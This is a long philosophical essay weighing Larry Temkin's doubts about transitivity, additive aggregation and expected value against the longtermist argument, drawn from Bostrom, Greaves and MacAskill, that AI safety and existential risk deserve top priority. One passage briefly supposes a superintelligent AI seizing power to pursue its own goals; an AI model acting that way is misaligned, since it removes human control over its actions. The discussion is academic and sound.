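# Larry Temkin's philosophy and the longtermist case for prioritizing AI risk

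## The longtermist case for putting existential risk and AI first

Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority. *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) contrasts it with familiar appeals to plan decades or a century ahead, and discusses effects thousands or even millions of years away. Strong longtermism goes further and holds that impact on the far future is the most important feature of our most important decisions. Its defenders usually conclude that reducing existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a comparably bad and permanent loss of humanity's prospects, should come before most other ways of doing good. Advanced artificial intelligence is among the sources of risk that worry them most.

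Larry Temkin is a moral philosopher who doubts several of the assumptions behind that conclusion. He took his doctorate at Princeton in 1983 under Derek Parfit, whose *Reasons and Persons* made future generations a central subject of moral philosophy, and he later taught for many years at Rutgers. *Rethinking the Good* (2012) is his main work on how to compare outcomes. *Being Good in a World of Need* (2022) deals with aid to the poor and with effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and time. Temkin also supervised Nick Beckstead, whose 2013 thesis argued that what matters most is doing what is best for humanity's long-term trajectory. In a July 2022 interview with Ben Yeoh for Then Do Better, Temkin called the thesis brilliant and "hugely influential in the effective altruism community", but objected that it takes expected utility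 theory as the fundamental principle of rationality. He listed nuclear war, biological and chemical weapons, asteroids and pandemics as dangers that effective altruists now work on, but not rogue AI, which Yeoh brought up.

### Four ideas behind the argument

The expected value of an option is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a rescue team can save ten miners for certain, or can try a deeper shaft with a 5% chance of saving a thousand. The deeper shaft has an expected value of 50 lives, so a team that ranks options by expected value alone will try it, despite the 95% chance of saving nobody. Temkin usually aims his criticism at expected utility theory, the more general theory that a rational agent chooses the option with the highest expected utility.

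Additive aggregation means measuring how good an outcome is by summing its benefits and harms. If a headache counts as one unit of harm and a lost leg as 10,000, then 10,001 headaches are worse than one lost leg.

Transitivity is the principle that if A is better than B, it is also better than anything worse than B. A hospital board that prefers the first of three building plans to the second, and the second to the third, can therefore reject the third without comparing it directly with the first.

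On the total view, the best population is the one with the greatest sum of well-being. Ten billion people at a well-being level of 50 have a total of 500 billion, and twenty billion people at level 30 have a total of 600 billion. The larger population is therefore better on this view, even though everyone in it has a worse life than anyone in the smaller one.

### Bostrom's calculation

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave the argument its best-known number. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he supposes that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and that at least a billion people can live on it sustainably. That comes to at least 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would therefore be worth at least 10⁸ (a hundred million) lives.

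This figure is cautious because it leaves out space settlement and the possibility of conscious software. Including software minds raises his lower bound on the lives at stake to 10⁵². Bostrom writes that one might therefore argue that even the tiniest reduction of existential risk has more expected value than the certainty of any ordinary good, such as saving a billion lives. He draws from this a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any future without existential catastrophe. He does not offer it as an absolute principle, and he grants that there are other moral ends. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* quotes a blunter claim from his essay "Astronomical Waste", written ten years earlier, that for risk-neutral utilitarians who accept the total view, minimizing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

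The multiplication is correct, but the reduction in risk is larger than it sounds. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) notes that Bostrom's 10⁻⁸ must be a drop in cumulative risk, the chance that catastrophe strikes at any point in the whole billion years. For humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting those ten million centuries, the risk per century has to be under about two in a million. Many longtermists put the risk this century at 15 to 20%. Bostrom's reduction would therefore require risk per century to fall by a factor of at least roughly a hundred thousand, and to stay that low through distant centuries that people alive today can do little to affect. His figure could still hold if risk is high now but will soon drop to a permanently low level, which longtermists call the time of perils hypothesis. Without some such assumption, it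 is hard to see how a modest improvement in safety today could save anything like 10⁸ lives.

### Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for AI

Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill give the most careful statement of the case in *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), a working paper of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. Their thesis about value makes two claims about the most important decisions people now face. The first is that any option close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, which begins about a hundred years from now. The second is that any such option does much more good in the far future than in the near future. They judge these benefits on the information available at the time of choice. They also defend a parallel thesis about what people ought to do.

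One objection to longtermism is that the effects of any action fade into noise over the centuries. Greaves and MacAskill call this the washing-out hypothesis. They accept it for many decisions, but not for those that shift the odds between two persistent states of very different value. A persistent state is a condition of the world that, once entered, can be expected to last an extremely long time. Extinction is the clearest example, because humanity is very unlikely to evolve twice. Survival is another, if humanity's expected future is as long as they think.

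AI gives them further cases. A superintelligent system, one that far outperforms humans in almost all domains, might seize power to pursue its own goals. Or an authoritarian government might develop such a system first and use it to entrench its ideology. Since software can be copied indefinitely and does not age, either regime could last as long as civilisation does.

Greaves and MacAskill estimate the number of future lives in scenarios ranging from 10¹⁴, if humanity stays on Earth for about as long as a typical mammalian species, to 10⁴⁵, if digital minds spread across the Milky Way. The large scenarios dominate any average. A credence of only 0.01% that biological humans fill the galaxy contributes 10³² expected lives, while a 50% chance that nobody comes after us only halves the total. Their main estimate is 10²⁴, which they consider low. Because they do not want the case to rest on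 tiny credences in speculative futures, they also use estimates of 10¹⁸ and a "restricted" 10¹⁴, which gives no weight to space settlement or digital minds.

Greaves and MacAskill put the chance that AI causes a catastrophe at least as bad as extinction this century at 0.1% or more. They suppose that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would avert 1% of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. That would reduce the risk by 1% of 0.1%, which is 0.001%, or one chance in 100,000. Since $1 billion is ten million times $100, each $100 would reduce the risk by an average of 10⁻¹². Multiplied by the three population estimates, that is equivalent to saving a trillion lives, a million lives, or 100 lives.

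For comparison, they use insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They treat this as a rough upper limit on what money can achieve in the near term and leave out any effect bednets may have on later centuries. The same method applied to other risks gives the following results.

| Lives saved, or the equivalent, per $100 | 10²⁴ future beings | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁴ |
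|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Stronger health systems against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Bednets (near-term effects only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

In the right-hand column, which excludes the speculative futures, pandemic preparedness is slightly less cost-effective than bednets and asteroid detection is far less so. Only AI safety still does better than bednets, by a factor of 4,000. On these figures, a reader who distrusts galactic populations has to rely on the AI estimate for the argument to work, and that estimate has the weakest evidence of the three. Asteroid counts and past spending on sky surveys are documented, but Greaves and MacAskill say that no hard quantitative evidence exists on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety.

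Thorstad's point about later risks also matters here. If the total risk of extinction stays at 20% in every century, humanity can expect only about four more centuries after this one, or some 40 billion lives at ten billion per century. A reduction of 10⁻¹² then saves 0.04 lives in expectation, hardly more than a bednet donation does. A longtermist can answer this, but only by letting a 1% possibility settle the matter. With a 1% credence that risk will soon fall and stay low, so that the restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives holds, the expected benefit rises back to about one life per $100, forty times the bednet figure.

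### How old the inputs are

The inputs to the AI estimate are now dated. For the risk, Greaves and MacAskill relied on a 2018 publication in which 352 AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5%, and on a 2008 survey at a conference on global catastrophes, which also had a median of 5%. They summarised expert opinion as 1 to 10%, then cut it to 0.1% to be conservative. For neglect, they cited the Open Philanthropy Project, which in 2020 was the only major foundation with AI risk as a key focus and was spending under $30 million a year on it. The assumption that $1 billion would avert 1% of catastrophes is their own judgment and is not based on a survey.

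Newer data would move the estimates in two directions. They are proportional to the risk, so restoring the researchers' 5% in place of 0.1% multiplies every AI figure by fifty. Higher spending would lower them, because the most useful projects presumably get funded first and each further billion should avert less risk than the one before. Greaves and MacAskill call neglectedness crucial to their argument and say they are not sure strong longtermism would still be true if the world already spent 10% of its output on the best long-term projects. Greaves and Tarsney take up that question in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, a chapter of the 2025 volume, but reach no firm conclusion. The original argument is also a chapter of that volume, but the figures given here are from the 2021 paper.

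Some of the people who built the case have since changed their emphasis. In *Against Maxipok*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) dispute the assumption that futures cluster at two extremes, either close to the best possible or close to worthless. If futures can fall anywhere in a wide range between these extremes, improving the futures in which humanity survives may compete as a priority with making survival more likely. Longtermists would then have less reason to concentrate their resources on existential risk. AI would not obviously become a lower priority, since whoever or whatever controls advanced AI could determine which of those middling futures comes about.

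A much less demanding argument also supports spending on AI safety. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that the case for preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters does not depend on longtermism, and that the longtermist argument goes too far because it would justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation. MacAskill noted in the *Existential Choices Symposium* (2025) that the US government values a statistical life at around $10 million, and that at this rate Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion to remove a 0.1 percentage point chance of a catastrophe that would kill them all. This calculation leaves out future generations. It supports spending far more on safety, but not the stronger claim that safety should come before nearly everything else, which is the one open to Temkin's doubts.

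### Where each assumption enters

The stronger claim can be laid out in four steps.

1. A catastrophe would prevent a vast number of future lives, and their absence is a loss. This needs a view about creating people. Bostrom states his openly: the value of a life does not depend on whether it already exists or has yet to be brought into existence. On a person-affecting view, by which one outcome is worse than another only if it is worse for someone, most of the loss from extinction disappears. The AI scenarios in which huge populations live badly under a hostile regime are less exposed to this objection.

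2. Losing 10¹⁴ lives is 10¹⁴ times as bad as losing one. This is additive aggregation, and again Bostrom writes it down, as the assumption that two similar lives have twice the value of one.

3. A 10⁻¹² chance of saving 10¹⁴ lives is worth as much as saving 100 for certain. Only expected value licenses this exchange. Someone could accept the first two steps in full, agree that extinction would be an astronomical loss, and still refuse to trade a hundred definite rescues for a chance of one in a trillion.

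4. Since $100 does more good in AI safety than in bednets, it does more good there than in any other near-term cause. Greaves and MacAskill do not compare AI safety with each charity in turn. They take bednets as the near-term ceiling and beat the ceiling, and the inference to everything beneath it relies on transitivity. So does the habit of giving each option a single score in lives per $100, because numbers on a scale are always transitively ordered.

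Greaves and MacAskill adopt expected value and the total view to make the calculation possible, but they consider both inessential. They argue that the conclusion still holds under risk aversion, extra concern for the worse off, and several rival views about population. They single out only one assumption as possibly essential, which is about how to treat very small probabilities. Their list of assumptions does not include transitivity, the one Temkin is best known for doubting.

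## Temkin's doubts about adding up benefits and ranking outcomes

Temkin attacks transitivity mainly with spectrum arguments. A spectrum argument describes a series of small changes, each of which seems to be an improvement, that ends in an outcome that seems worse than the starting point. In a 2012 review of Temkin's *Rethinking the Good*, Richard Kraut wrote that at least half of the book deals with these arguments. Temkin credits Stuart Rachels with the first spectrum argument against transitivity.

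### Torture and mosquito bites

Temkin (2014), in *Rethinking the Good – A Small Taste*, starts from two questions that he has put to lecture audiences for many years. The first is whether it would be better for you, or for someone you love, to have a pain of a certain intensity for a certain time or a slightly milder pain for two, three or five times as long. Nearly everyone prefers the shorter pain.

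He then describes two very long lives. One has fifteen mosquito bites a month and, at some point, two years of the worst torture imaginable. The torture does no lasting damage, and a pill afterwards removes all memory of it. The other life has sixteen bites a month and no torture. Nearly everyone prefers the life with sixteen bites, however long the lives last. At a 2012 lecture in Barcelona, an audience of about forty gave the usual answer to the first question unanimously and to the second with one dissenter. Temkin estimates that over 95% of the thousands of people he has asked give the usual answer to each.

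These answers conflict if "better than" is transitive. By the first answer, replacing the two years of torture with four years of pain that is almost as bad makes the life worse. Replacing that with eight years of slightly milder pain makes it worse again. After enough steps, the pain is no stronger than one extra mosquito bite a month, spread over most of the life. Each life in the series seemed worse than the one before, so by transitivity the last must be worse than the first. But the last life, with sixteen bites a month and no torture, seemed far better than the first.

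The lives have to be very long for this to work, since doubling two years thirty times gives more than two billion years. Temkin replies that the same problem arises when the pains are spread over many people living at once. Shows of hands in lecture halls are weak evidence of what people in general believe, but the argument depends only on both answers being hard to give up.

### Adding up in some comparisons and not in others

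Temkin's explanation is that different principles apply to different comparisons. When two pains are close in intensity, additive aggregation seems right, so the pain that lasts several times as long is worse. When one pain would wreck years of a life and the other would hardly affect it, the right principle seems to be anti-additive aggregation, which holds that in some comparisons no number of small benefits or harms outweighs a grave one. In the interview with Then Do Better, Temkin compared the bites to straws placed on a camel's back and blown off one at a time, so that the back never carries them all at once and never breaks.

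He applies the same principle across people. Suppose billions of people with wonderful lives could each have one more lick of a lollipop, but only if one other person suffers agony until death. If pleasures simply add up, enough licks would outweigh the agony, which most people find absurd.

If the relevant considerations change from one comparison to another, there is no reason to expect the results to form a single ranking. In tennis, one player can regularly beat a second, who beats a third, who beats the first, because different strengths matter in each matchup. Temkin connects this with the idea that value can be essentially comparative, meaning that how good an outcome is depends partly on what it is compared with. Handfield argues in *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity* that this idea gives intransitivity very limited support.

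Temkin is less committed to intransitivity than his reputation suggests. He once claimed that transitivity fails, but now considers that too strong. He thinks he has shown that three attractive claims cannot all be true: that "better than" is transitive, that a slightly milder pain is worse if it lasts much longer, and that no amount of trivial pain is worse than a long agony. He compares himself to a juggler who must drop one of several fragile balls and cannot decide which. He sounded less torn in the 2022 interview, where he said there is "very powerful reason to think they're not true" about the axioms of expected utility theory.

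### Pummer's hypersensitivity argument

Most critics keep transitivity. Shelly Kagan, in *The Costs of Transitivity* (2015), agrees that the beliefs conflict but is not inclined to give up transitivity, except in one troubling example involving infinity. Alastair Norcross and John Broome distrust our intuitions about very large numbers, so they can accept that enough mild pain is worse than torture. Alex Voorhoeve instead questions the judgments about the small steps.

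Pummer (2017) argues in *Spectrum arguments and hypersensitivity* that Temkin's other claims fit badly together even if we set transitivity aside. The argument compares other pains with two years of torture. Three years of torture are worse, and some longer period of slightly milder pain presumably is too. We can then ask, for each lower intensity down to the pain of a hangnail, whether some length of that pain would be worse than the two years of torture. Temkin's principle implies that no length of hangnail pain would be. So somewhere on the scale there must be two intensities that a sufferer could barely tell apart, where enough years of the stronger pain would be worse than the torture, but not even a trillion years of the weaker pain would be.

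Pummer calls this hypersensitivity, because a barely noticeable difference in intensity outweighs any difference in duration. The small steps in Temkin's chain seem convincing because rejecting one means accepting hypersensitivity, which seems absurd. But someone who already accepts it in comparisons with the torture has less reason to rule it out between neighbouring pains. Pummer concludes that the spectrum argument's reason for rejecting transitivity is too weak to outweigh the strong reason for accepting it.

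A defender of Temkin could answer that if value is essentially comparative, extra years may count for more when we compare two neighbouring pains than when we compare each with torture. Pummer replies that Temkin, who takes that view of value seriously, still finds transitivity plausible in itself, and that the demand for consistency here is plausible in the same way. This is a fair reply to Temkin, who is undecided, but it has less force against someone who has already given up transitivity.

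Pummer's argument doesn't show that simple addition is right, either. Anyone it persuades must still accept either that enough hangnail pain is worse than torture or that a slight difference in intensity can outweigh any length of time. The first option suits longtermists because it lets small amounts add up without limit. The second keeps both transitivity and a limit on aggregation.

### Money pumps

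Another defence of transitivity is that people with cyclic preferences can lose money and gain nothing. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Starting with A, this person should be willing to swap it for C, and then C for B. They will then pay a small fee to swap B for A, and end up with the original item and less money. A foundation whose staff ranked three programmes in a circle could waste its budget in the same way, by moving a grant from one to the next and paying for each move.

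The usual reply is that a sensible person would foresee the exploitation and refuse to trade. Dougherty, in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, offers a modified series of deals meant to defeat that reply. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Synchronic and Diachronic*, finds that another version designed to escape the standard objections faces parallel ones. Temkin discusses the issue in *Rethinking the Good*. Pummer rejects the spectrum argument, but he refers readers to Temkin's discussion and agrees that exploitation arguments for transitivity fail. Even a successful exploitation argument would show only that cyclic preferences are costly to act on, not whether the outcomes themselves can form a cycle.

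### Is there a best use of money?

Temkin uses the example of a car buyer to show what is lost if "better than" is not transitive. The buyer tests seven cars two at a time and discards the worse one each time. If car A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A, then which car is left depends on the order of the tests, and whichever one the buyer chooses, another is better.

A cyclic ranking is a problem for strong longtermism, which Greaves and MacAskill define in terms of options close to the best, because a cycle may have no best option. But it is equally a problem for someone who thinks bednets are the best use of money. Suppose that AI safety is better than pandemic preparedness, pandemic preparedness is better than bednets, and bednets are better than AI safety. Each option is then worse than one of the others, so a donor has no more reason to complain about one choice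 than about another, and the cycle doesn't favour poverty relief.

It is also unclear whether real causes form such a cycle. A spectrum argument needs a long series of finely graded options, while donors usually choose among a few very different ones. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have built a series out of small changes in probability, which is more relevant to existential risk. Longtermists could also rely less on transitivity by comparing AI safety directly with every rival, instead of only with bednets. If AI safety were better than each rival, it would be the best option even if the rivals formed a cycle.

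Ben Yeoh, Temkin's interviewer, draws a stronger conclusion in an essay on *Essays on Longtermism*. Yeoh wants donors to consider expected-value arguments about vast futures without treating them as decisive. This is partly because the volume cites Temkin without working through his arguments, and Steele's chapter on the value of additional lives holds transitivity fixed. It is also partly because of Ruth Chang's view that some options are neither better than, worse than, nor equal to each other. Yeoh, who acknowledges not being an academic philosopher, guesses that there is a 20% chance Temkin is right about intransitivity. That figure seems to rest on another guess, about how many philosophers agree with Temkin. Yeoh's conclusion also needs more support than intransitivity, because the mere possibility of cyclical rankings is no reason to hold back from AI safety in particular.

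### Small benefits and small chances

Although the case for AI safety depends on enormous sums, Temkin's anti-additive aggregation principle gives a critic of longtermism no reason to deny that losing 10¹⁴ future lives is vastly worse than losing one. The principle denies that many trivial benefits, such as licks of a lollipop, can add up to outweigh a serious loss, such as a death. Here the losses being added are all of the same kind.

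Each person's chance of benefiting is small. On Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate, spending on AI safety the $4,000 that would save one life through bednets raises that chance by about one in 25 billion for each of 10¹⁴ future people, for an expected total of 4,000 lives. The spectrum argument concerns small benefits and does not show how to treat small chances of large ones.

Karri Heikkinen and Emma Curran take up that problem in working papers of the Global Priorities Institute. Their arguments are mainly about what we owe to people, whereas Temkin's are about how good outcomes are. What we owe to people may not be what produces the best outcome. Curran imagines an unconscious man on a railway line and a bystander who can stop the train, but doing so would make all its passengers late. Someone could believe that enough delays add up to something worse than a death and still think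 the bystander must stop the train.

### Heikkinen's two donors

In *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, Heikkinen (2022) considers two kinds of view that limit aggregation. On a fully non-aggregative view, we must always help the person with the strongest claim. On a partially aggregative view, we may add up weaker claims only if they are close enough in strength to the strongest one. For example, ten people facing severe disability can outweigh one person facing death, but no number of people with headaches can.

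In Heikkinen's first case, Lisa has $1 million to spend on medical treatment in the United States. She can save one person from death now, or set up a foundation that will treat at least a million minor ailments over the coming centuries. On either kind of view she must save the life, while a longtermist would apparently choose the foundation. The case resembles Temkin's lollipop example, but few longtermists prioritize minor ailments. Heikkinen argues that preventing extinction has a similar structure, because being brought into existence is plausibly a smaller benefit to a person than being freed from extreme poverty. Many philosophers deny that being brought into existence benefits anyone, and AI catastrophes that would kill or oppress people who exist anyway do not have this structure.

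The second case is closer to the real choice. Sarah can give $1 million to GiveDirectly, which would certainly help about a thousand poor households a great deal, or to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose AI research has a very small chance of greatly improving an enormous number of future lives. Heikkinen follows Johann Frick in measuring claims *ex ante*, by people's prospects before anyone knows how things turn out. Frick supports this measure with an example about vaccination. Suppose that one programme leaves each of a million children with a 1% risk of death, and another is certain to kill 10,000 children whose names we know. The expected number of deaths is the same, yet the first programme seems clearly preferable, because no child faces certain death. By the *ex ante* measure, a poor household that is certain to benefit has a stronger claim than a future person with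 a tiny chance of a similar benefit, so Sarah should choose GiveDirectly.

Heikkinen qualifies this verdict in a footnote. If identified people always came first, we would have to let any number of unidentified people die to save one identified person. To avoid that, Heikkinen assumes that the AI donation has a higher expected value than GiveDirectly, but not overwhelmingly higher. Longtermists usually claim that the difference is overwhelming, so the case does not challenge their standard position.

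Greaves and MacAskill gave two replies in the 2019 version of their paper. The first was that limits on aggregation are most plausible as claims about duty, so they do not affect the claim that improving the far future does the most good. Heikkinen answers that if the longtermist option is sometimes impermissible, the fact that it is best gives us no guidance. The second reply was that we are obliged to act in at least some cases where acting does very little for any particular other person, such as voting, joining an important protest, or fighting for Britain in the Second World War. Heikkinen responds that on a partially aggregative view small benefits do matter, except when they compete with a much stronger claim, so you should vote unless voting means leaving someone to die.

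That answer works for a donor who must choose between a dying patient and a research institute. It is weaker when the costs of safety are spread over many people. A law that makes AI companies test their systems, and slightly raises prices for millions of customers, may not give anyone a strong claim against it.

### Curran's case of Arthur

Curran (2022), in *Longtermism, aggregation, and catastrophic risk*, gives an example about AI. Arthur, a philanthropist, can fund either a treatment that will almost certainly save ten patients' lives or AI security research. A country of 100 million people faces a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal AI catastrophe, and donating to the research would halve that risk. In expectation, the research saves 50 lives, five times as many as the treatment.

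*Ex ante*, each patient has a claim against near-certain death, and each citizen has a claim against an additional risk of one in two million. Someone who rejects aggregation entirely must treat the patients. Someone who accepts it in part could add up the citizens' claims only if they were close enough in strength to the patients' claims, and Curran argues that they are not. Her test is whether a person may protect the smaller interest rather than the larger one. For example, if Harry sees a child choking on the other side of a dangerous road, he must cross, even though there is a tiny chance that a car will kill him. By this test, claims against tiny risks do not count against claims to be saved from near-certain death.

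A longtermist might prefer to measure claims *ex post*, by the harms that people end up suffering, whoever they are. Curran accepts that this would help if the citizens' risks were independent. Arthur could then expect to save about fifty people, and could justify his choice to the ten patients on that ground. But the citizens would either all die in an AI catastrophe or all survive, so the donation will almost certainly save nobody. Curran therefore discounts each of the 100 million possible deaths by 99.99995% and concludes that the patients still come first.

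Bednets also differ from AI safety in that they reduce independent risks rather than a shared one. A net only modestly reduces each child's risk of death, so no child has as strong a claim as a dying patient. But because malaria kills children separately, a large donor can expect to prevent some deaths, even without knowing which children will be saved.

*Longtermism and aggregation* (Curran 2025), a journal article that develops the same case, cites Temkin's 2012 book for the view that small harms never add up to something worse than a large one. Curran sets that view aside, partly because it seems implausible, but thinks much of the argument would carry over to it. That is doubtful, because the catastrophe in Arthur's case would kill 100 million people, which is far worse than ten deaths on Temkin's principle, as on any other. The objection to longtermism succeeds only if a tiny chance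 of survival counts as a tiny benefit, and the spectrum argument does not establish that.

Other work supports the claim that longtermism conflicts with limits on aggregation. In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, Curran argues that longtermism is largely incompatible with contractualism, a moral theory concerned with what we can justify to each individual. Marina Moreno's *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?* concludes that a strong rejection of aggregation probably does not support strong longtermism.

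Curran concedes in the 2022 paper that the conflict may instead count against the limits on aggregation. The same reasoning would rule out many precautions that societies already take, including some against natural disasters. Curran suggests there may be no consistent theory on which we must save the man on the railway line and are also allowed to guard against catastrophes.

The seriousness of the conflict also depends on who is choosing. Arthur's donation reduces each citizen's risk by one in two million. A government programme that reduced it by a tenth of a percentage point would give each citizen a claim two thousand times as strong. Harry must accept a tiny risk to save a child, but it is much less obvious that he must accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of being killed.

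## Tiny probabilities, vast payoffs and the limits of expected value

Temkin's main example against betting on the far future comes from *Being Good in a World of Need*. He chose its numbers only for illustration. Donors can fund one of two projects. One, Poverty Elimination, is certain to help 100 million people who would otherwise live only 15 years each, at a well-being level of −50. With help, they would live for 75 years at level 100. Preventing the 15 bad years is worth 75 billion units of value, and the 75 good years are worth another 750 billion, for a total of 825 billion.

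The alternative, Asteroid Deflector, has a one-in-a-thousand chance of working. There is a 1 in 250,000 chance that an asteroid will end all life on Earth in the next 200 years, so the project raises humanity's chance of survival by four in a billion. Temkin supposes that if humanity survives those 200 years, there is a 90% chance of a golden future, in which at least 100 billion people at a time live at level 200 for 500 million years. Surviving the 200 years therefore has an expected value of 9 × 10²¹ units. The project's expected value is four billionths of this, or 36,000 billion units, which is more than 43 times the value of Poverty Elimination.

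The donors then receive more money and learn that a crucial component of the deflector has a 1 in 20 chance of failing. A backup machine would be worth 5% of 36,000 billion, or 1,800 billion, so it also beats Poverty Elimination. When they receive money again, they learn that the backup has a 50% chance of failing. A second backup would be worth 900 billion, so the 100 million people go without help for a third time. If the second backup were just as unreliable, a third would be worth only 450 billion, and Poverty Elimination would have the higher expected value. But with a larger future, more backups would beat Poverty Elimination, and Temkin's future is small by longtermist standards. It contains about 2.5 × 10¹⁷ lives, compared with 10²⁴ in Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate.

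Temkin agrees that existential risk deserves significant resources and that it is very important for high-quality life to exist as far into the future as possible. He also thinks expected value should partly guide such choices, but he denies that it settles them. Expected utility theory is "a tool, nothing more", and it cannot determine how much weight its own results deserve. In his view, donors who choose the deflector have gone badly wrong, and each backup makes the mistake worse.

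This is a judgment about a case, and a convinced longtermist will not share it. Temkin expects this, and says that effective altruists who focus on existential risk should accept the reasoning in the example as a vindication of their view.

### How small are the real probabilities?

In correspondence quoted in the book, Beckstead replied to Temkin that asteroid defence "may be among the least effective of existential risk interventions". Effective altruists think they can get returns thousands or millions of times better from work on nuclear weapons policy, AI and threats to liberal democracy. Greaves and MacAskill's figures fit Beckstead's remark. On their main estimate, $100 spent on AI safety does over three million times as much good as $100 spent finding the remaining large asteroids, although the AI figure is based on their own judgment.

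Temkin answers that the better projects will eventually have all the money they can use. Even then, under expected utility theory, the next dollar should go to Asteroid Deflector rather than to the poor. He is right about what the theory implies. But donors today are choosing among the better projects, so they learn little from his point about whether to fund AI safety now.

The probabilities also differ greatly. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $1 billion of AI work would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe, which is 2,500 times Temkin's four in a billion. Temkin doesn't say what his projects would cost, but at the bednet rate of $4,000 per life, saving 100 million people would cost $400 billion. A donor with that much money could fund the AI programme 400 times over, though with diminishing returns.

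Many philosophers call it fanaticism to give up a sure good for a tiny chance of an enormous one. Greaves and MacAskill regard this charge as one of the most plausible ways for their argument to fail. They imagine a choice between saving a thousand people for certain and a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble has a thousand times the expected value, yet they grant that it seems at least permissible to save the thousand.

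They reply that the chances are not that small when a whole society acts. Cycling 35 miles or driving 500 miles carries a one-in-a-million risk of death, and nobody thinks wearing a helmet or a seat belt is fanatical. They estimate that $1 billion of AI work has a one-in-100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe, which is ten times higher.

They are less sure about individuals. On the same estimate, a $10,000 donation reduces the risk by one in ten billion, a fortieth of the reduction from Asteroid Deflector. The closest everyday comparison they find is wearing a seat belt for a one-mile drive, which lowers the risk of death by about one in a billion, and they doubt that this reduction is why people wear seat belts on short trips. They are inclined to trust their judgment about society and to distrust intuitions about very low probabilities. This has some support, because 100,000 donations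 of $10,000 make up the $1 billion. If every donor refuses because the chance is too small, nobody funds a programme that a government could sensibly have paid for.

### Continuity

Temkin stresses that expected utility theory assumes transitivity. It also assumes continuity, the principle that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. In a 2001 paper, Temkin accepted this for outcomes that differ only slightly, but doubted it where the worst outcome is a disaster. He described a series of yearly incomes that starts above a million dollars and falls to zero, one dollar at a time. A good enough chance of gaining a dollar makes up for a small risk of losing one, but no chance of an extra dollar seems worth even the smallest risk of a rich person losing everything.

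Temkin argued that these judgments conflict if "better than" is transitive and replacing a prize in a lottery with an equally good one never changes the lottery's value. In *Value and Unacceptable Risk*, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2005) found that his proof is circular because it assumes that a lottery's value is its expected utility, which trivially implies continuity.

They offer a better proof. Take five outcomes, from *a* (the best) down to *e* (the worst), and suppose that continuity holds for neighbours:

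- *b* is as good as a gamble between *a* and *c*;
- *c* is as good as a gamble between *b* and *d*;
- *d* is as good as a gamble between *c* and *e*.

We can replace *d* in the middle gamble with the gamble between *c* and *e*, then substitute the result for *c* in the top one. It follows that *b* is as good as a compound gamble that can yield nothing better than *a* and carries some risk of *e*. If the worse prize has a 50% chance at each stage, the risk of *e* is one in eight.

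Temkin's series has about a million steps. At the same odds, the risk of ruin would be one in a number with about 300,000 digits, and it is hard to be sure that a dollar could never be worth that risk. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz answer that people do take small risks of death for trivial gains, as when they cross a busy street to hunt for a bargain, but that someone who refuses need not be unreasonable. They consider giving up transitivity a desperate measure. They suspect that continuity already fails somewhere among the small steps, and note that the principle about replacing prizes is notoriously controversial.

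Doubts about continuity give little support to Temkin's side of the Asteroid Deflector case. If we reject continuity and extinction is the disaster, no chance of a small gain could justify any added risk of it. Safety would then take even stricter priority over minor benefits than it does under expected value. But rescuing 100 million people is not a minor benefit, so this principle doesn't settle whether the rescue should come before the deflector.

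### Capping the value of the future

In *Rethinking the Good*, Temkin sketches a capped model that would limit the value of the future more directly. Each ideal, such as well-being, equality or freedom, can add only so much to an outcome's overall goodness. If well-being were capped at one-fiftieth of the golden future's value, Asteroid Deflector would be worth about 720 billion units, less than Poverty Elimination.

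Temkin offers the model tentatively and says a different one might capture the idea better. He favourably cites counterexamples to capped models from an unpublished 2009 paper by Beckstead. Beckstead's later work with Teruji Thomas gives a more general account of the drawbacks of limiting value in this way.

### The devil's 50,000 trades

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine that you are on your deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. You accept, and he offers 100 years with probability 0.999². Each swap multiplies the years by ten and barely lowers the probability, so each seems clearly worth making. You make 50,000 swaps and die that night, holding a ticket that had less than one chance in 10²¹ of giving you 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years.

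The case has the same structure as Temkin's spectrum argument, with probability in place of the intensity of pain. Beckstead and Thomas see this as an advantage, because probability has a well-understood scale with no natural boundary between high and low. They show that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects must have at least one of three features. On a reckless theory, an arbitrarily tiny chance of a large enough gain is better than any sure good, so every trade is worth making. On a timid theory, a tiny drop in a payoff's probability can outweigh an arbitrarily large increase in its size, so at least one trade is not worth making. On a non-transitive theory, every trade can be worth making even though the last ticket is not better than the first.

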